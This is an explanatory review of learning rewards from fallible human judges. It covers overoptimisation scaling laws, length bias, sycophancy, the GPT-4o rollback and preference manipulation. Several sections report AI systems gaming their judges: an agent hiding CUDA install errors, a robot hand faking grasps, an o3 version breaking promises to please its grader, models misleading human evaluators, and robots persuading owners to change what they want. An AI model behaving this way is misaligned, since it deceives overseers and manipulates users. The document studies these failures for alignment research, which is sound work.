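Every method for dealing with unreliable judges assumes something about how they make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that mistakes are equally likely on every pair. RIME's filter works only if mistakes are the answers that fit worst with the rest. Some researchers assume a particular bias and estimate its strength. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015, cited by Armstrong and Mindermann) inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. They also showed that an algorithm that treats all errors as random will wrongly estimate what a person wants if she keeps making the same mistake. Another approach starts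 by assuming that people are nearly rational, then fits a flexible model of their planning to their behavior.

These methods can correct the biases they include, but a bias that nobody thought of will still look like a preference. Experiments can help to find such biases. For example, researchers could show a judge the same pair of runs with and without the sound of the motor. If her answer changes, the noise influenced it. Researchers could then ask her whether it should have, since that depends on her values. But her answer may not settle the matter, because Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

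## Can the learner influence the judgements it is trained on?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. Instead, the hand learned to move in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth (OpenAI, *Learning from human preferences*, 2017).

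The judges may have answered as carefully as anyone could from that camera angle. The hand didn't need any information about the camera. If some of its movements happened to look like a grasp, the judges would prefer them and training would make them more common. Because the agent produces the behaviour that people judge, training can make an error more frequent as well as reproduce it. A judge who would misread one in a thousand randomly chosen clips may misread most of the clips she sees by the end of training.

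### An error message that nobody sees

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what an agent learns from a judge who sees only part of what happens. Instead of the trajectory $\tau$ she sees an observation $o$, such as a log file. She forms a belief $B(\tau \mid o)$ about which trajectories could have produced it, and judges by the return she expects:

$$U_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_{\tau} B(\tau \mid o)\, R(\tau)$$

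An algorithm that assumes she saw everything will treat $U_{\text{obs}}$ as the true return. The policy then maximises how good its behaviour looks to her, even with unlimited answers.

In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The user judges the work by the log, and the agent can run the installation with a command that suppresses error messages. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, and installing CUDA adds another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further 1. Suppose half of all attempts succeed.

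If only the drivers appear in the log, the agent either stopped after installing them or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. A judge who thinks these two cases are equally likely expects a return of $(1 - 5)/2 = -2$.

| What happened | True return | Return the judge expects |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |
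| Agent stopped after the drivers | 1 | −2 |

An attempt that shows errors returns 3.5 on average, and the judge values it at 3.5. An attempt that hides them returns only 3, but she values it at 4.5, so the agent learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the learned policy looks better to the judge than the best policy does and makes her overestimate its results by more.

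A more suspicious judge would prevent this. With these numbers, the agent no longer gains by hiding errors once she thinks a silent log is more than 5/6 likely to conceal a failure. But suspicion can also do harm. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers. A judge who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values stopping at −4.4. She prefers an open attempt, which returns −2.5 on average, so the agent learns to make an attempt that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, because the agent gives up some return to avoid looking worse than it is.

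They proved that if each state always produces the same observation, at least one of these two faults must occur whenever the policy that looks best isn't the one that is best. The result also covers Direct Preference Optimization, which has no separate reward model.

### Showing the judge more

The direct remedy is to show the judge what she is missing, as the white lines did. A log that always recorded errors would remove the problem in the CUDA example. This remedy is less practical when an agent's work fills thousands of log lines, because the judge may not have time to read them.

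Lang and colleagues also tried correcting for what the judge can't see. They gave the algorithm the judge's exact beliefs and had it look for rewards that would explain her answers given those beliefs. In four simulated settings, the ordinary method never found the best policy. The corrected method found it in three, though they consider one of those successes luck.

In the fourth setting, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the judge's answers can't show how much each kind of success is worth. Some reward functions that fit all her answers therefore give a high reward for success with the messages off. The correction also depends on knowing what the judge believes. Lang and colleagues proved that small mistakes about her beliefs cause at most small errors in the learned return, but only if her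 answers leave no ambiguity of this kind.

### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

Training can go wrong even when the judge sees everything and the reward model is right about nearly all ordinary behaviour. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible responses to a prompt. It gives a good response (true quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a poor one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward model's score is weighted 60% on true quality and 40% on an irrelevant feature.

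Suppose the feature is flattery, which only the poor response contains. The three scores are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The reward model still ranks the two common responses correctly, so a test on ordinary responses would make it look reliable. As in the formula behind Direct Preference Optimization, each response's probability changes in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation:

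| Optimisation | Good response | Mediocre response | Poor response | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mainly replaces mediocre responses with good ones, and quality improves. Once few mediocre responses are left, the score can rise much further only if flattering responses replace good ones. The score keeps rising while quality falls below its starting level.

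Some errors do no such damage. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. Purely random errors make the improvement look larger than it is, but need not reverse it. If the errors are independent of quality and both follow normal distributions with the same spread, half of any gain in score is a real gain in quality. For quality to fall, the errors have to raise the scores of particular kinds of response that optimisation can find.

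### How far to push a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then optimised responses against the smaller models.

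They used two kinds of optimisation. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The other was reinforcement learning. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the original model, they found that true quality followed

$$\text{Best-of-}n:\quad R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$
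$$\text{Reinforcement learning}:\quad R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ (a different quantity from the one in the table) reflects how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, best-of-n quality peaks at $d = 2$, or picking from about 150 responses, and returns to its starting level at $d = 4$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

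More comparisons and larger reward models both helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. But these experiments measure only how far a reward model departs from its judge. If the judge is biased, that bias is included in what the formulas treat as true quality, so with human judges real quality could start to fall sooner than the formulas predict.

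The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, which in these experiments worked like stopping the training early. It made the policy settle sooner but didn't improve quality at any given distance from the starting policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. Limiting optimisation can therefore prevent quality from declining, but setting the right limit requires knowing where quality peaks.

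Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect that point to the amount of data. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. The limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons: a lower one wastes information, and a higher one risks exploiting errors. They tested the dependence on $M$ with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a reward model as the judge, and the formula fitted closely. It implies slow progress. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, those 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

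However, distance from the original model isn't always a good warning sign. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of a model for legal reasoning, accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% early in training, while the KL divergence was still below 0.01. The curve can also take other shapes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an analysis of methods like best-of-n in which quality may rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the reward model's errors.

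Another safeguard is to update the reward model as the policy changes, so that judges see the new behaviour and can correct the scores. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round brings less improvement. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Its remedy is to give the reward model information from inside the policy's network, so that the scoring can adapt during training. Updating the reward model does not help, however, if the judges also prefer responses containing apologies.

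### Longer answers

Length is one of the easiest features for a language model to change. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite a model whose answers became longer and worse when it was trained against a reward model based on upvotes from a question-and-answer site. The legal model in *Better Call Reward* also gave longer answers by the end of training, by 86 words on average, with more citations and legal jargon, but its accuracy on 320 test questions had fallen by 43 percentage points.

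A designer can correct for length by subtracting more from the score the longer a response is. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction on methods like Direct Preference Optimization, measuring quality by GPT-4's verdicts. Quality followed the same formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. The correction changed the quality the policy reached at a given distance, but it didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

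One possible reason is that a learner penalized for length can still use other shortcuts, such as a confident tone. A detailed question may also need a long answer, so a fixed penalty can replace a bias toward long answers with one toward short ones.

### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a mistaken belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five chatbots they tested. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the chatbots often apologised for correct answers and sometimes replaced them with wrong ones. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The chatbots also praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it.

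To see whether human preferences encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model predicted the judges' choices from these labels. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and judges also favoured truthful responses.

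*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The responses people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate, and therefore not sycophantic. Preference data thus seems to encourage sycophancy in particular situations rather than everywhere. That can still matter, since the flattering response in the earlier example made up only 2% of the total before training.

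Sharma and colleagues selected responses with the reward model used to train Claude 2, and this optimisation increased some kinds of sycophancy and decreased others. They then added a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the reward model was scoring, and the selected responses became more truthful. Without that request, the reward model had therefore scored some less truthful responses above more truthful ones. The fix was simple, but it worked only because the researchers already knew which fault to look for.

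### A disputed experiment on misleading answers

Wen and colleagues asked whether training a language model can make people worse at judging its output. In a reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Judges could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests on it.

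The researchers trained the model for the reading task with two different reward models. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, which they had chosen to imitate how people check code. Afterwards, judges approved more of the outputs in every setting, although the outputs were hardly more often correct:

| Setting | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
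|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the programming task, the judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort. But the wrong programs had become harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. On the reading task, the model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself.

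Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The reward models scored the arguments without seeing the story, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The language model saw only a shortened version of the story, which in roughly 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

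When they gave both models the full story, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only the setting with the general reward model, without human judges, and switched to a newer language model that reasoned before answering. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but perhaps not all of the original result. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may explain why the programs were so dense.

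Wen replied that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the full text of the story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help in checking the arguments. The judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment did approve more wrong answers, and the critique doesn't change that. But the experiment is better evidence about training in which the source of the reward can't check the facts, as in the CUDA example, than about ordinary training.

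### Help from AI critics

If a judge would recognise an error but doesn't have time to find it, another language model could help by criticising the answer, writing tests for a program, or arguing the opposite side in a debate. Wen and colleagues list these methods, but note that most studies of them had not tested whether they catch subtle errors that mislead people. If the critic's own training rewarded criticism that people found convincing, it too could learn to mislead them, by raising plausible but mistaken objections.

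Looking inside the network is not yet a substitute. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity to recognise flawed programs. It worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write such programs, but did little better than guessing on programs from their own trained model.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the language model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it a few days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

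The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse. Users rated single responses rather than comparing them, but such ratings have the same weakness as comparisons if people approve of being agreed with.

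The tests before release didn't stop the update. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't show that it has become sycophantic. Some expert testers, who were judging the model's behaviour by a different standard, thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

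The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it "focused too much on short-term feedback". This suggests asking people later, once they know how things turned out. A user who was happy with the CUDA log will feel differently after discovering that the software doesn't run, and someone who followed a chatbot's advice to quit a job can say more about that advice six months later than right after receiving it.

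Waiting has drawbacks, though, because the answers arrive slowly, many users never report back, and it is hard to tell which of many replies made the difference. In its fuller account, OpenAI mostly announced changes to how it tests and approves new models, such as adding tests for sycophancy and treating behaviour problems as grounds for delaying a release. The changes didn't include training on delayed outcomes, so the episode gives a reason to try that remedy but no evidence of how well it works.

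### Learning what the grader wants

The robot hand could fool its judges without representing them. A capable language model may also learn what its scoring process tends to reward and aim for that directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for this *reward-seeking* in unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training.

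Reward-seeking, where a model does whatever its grader rewards, is hard to detect because it looks the same as good behaviour whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. To tell the two apart, researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to finish a task.

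| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The trend was similar for neutral choices of programming style, such as which quotation marks to use. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, although the trend was stronger on some tests than others. When a test instead made it choose between users and the leadership, its choices changed comparatively little during training.

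An automatic program scored the code in this study, so the results don't show that models trained on human comparisons develop the same tendency, or that released models have it to the same degree. But human judges also have predictable preferences, and a model could learn to cater to them.

This fault is harder to train away than a bias towards long answers. To counter a length bias, judges can compare more pairs in which the shorter response is better. But a model that correctly predicts what its judges will reward will choose the shorter response in those cases and receive full reward. Højmark and colleagues' method can measure the tendency but doesn't remove it.

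### Changing what the judge wants

So far, the judge's goals have stayed the same and the agent has affected only what she sees or believes. An agent that learns its reward from a person while it acts can also gain by changing what that person wants. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of learning process by how much control the agent has over the reward it ends up with:

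- In an *uninfluenceable* process, the learned reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change.
- In an *unriggable* process, the agent can't push the result toward a reward it prefers. On average, every policy leads to the same learned reward.
- In a *riggable* process, it can.

Suppose a robot has to find out whether its owner wants tea or coffee, and the two are equally likely at the start. If the robot asks a neutral question and the owner reports a settled taste, the process is uninfluenceable. If the robot can talk the owner into wanting whichever drink is easier to make, the process is riggable. If the robot can persuade the owner to let a coin decide, the process is unriggable, because the chance of tea is still 50%. But the robot has still influenced it, because the result no longer depends on what the owner wanted.

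An agent in a riggable process may choose something that is worse by every standard it is learning about. Suppose a robot can make a breakfast that scores 10 for speed and 3 for taste. If the robot doesn't interfere, its owner will decide that taste is what matters, and the robot will get 3. If it first spends a few minutes persuading the owner to care about speed instead, breakfast will be late and cold, scoring 9 for speed and 2 for taste. Both scores are lower, but the robot now gets 9, so it learns to persuade the owner.

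The paper's remedy is to use the reward that the agent would have learned if it had followed a fixed policy that it can't choose, such as asking one neutral question. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, so the agent gains nothing by persuading the person. But the method requires an estimate of what the person would have said under that fixed policy. Designers can calculate this in small simulations, but nobody knows it for a person who has talked to a chatbot every day for a year.

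It is also unclear whether people's original preferences should always take priority over their later ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the usual formal model of reinforcement learning with a set of possible reward functions $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ represents what the person currently wants. The agent's actions can change $\theta$, and the same event may be good under one value of $\theta$ and bad under another. The paper shows that existing training methods may systematically reward questionable influence in this setting, because they were not designed for preferences that the agent can change.

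The designer has to decide which preferences count. If the person's later preferences count, the breakfast robot gets credit for persuasion. Checking outcomes later makes this worse, because it gives an agent more time to change the standard people judge it by. If only the original preferences count, a music teacher's program gets no credit when a pupil comes to love music she used to find dull. Most people would welcome that change and object to the robot's persuasion, but the person ends up satisfied in both cases, so the designer can't distinguish them from later comparisons alone.
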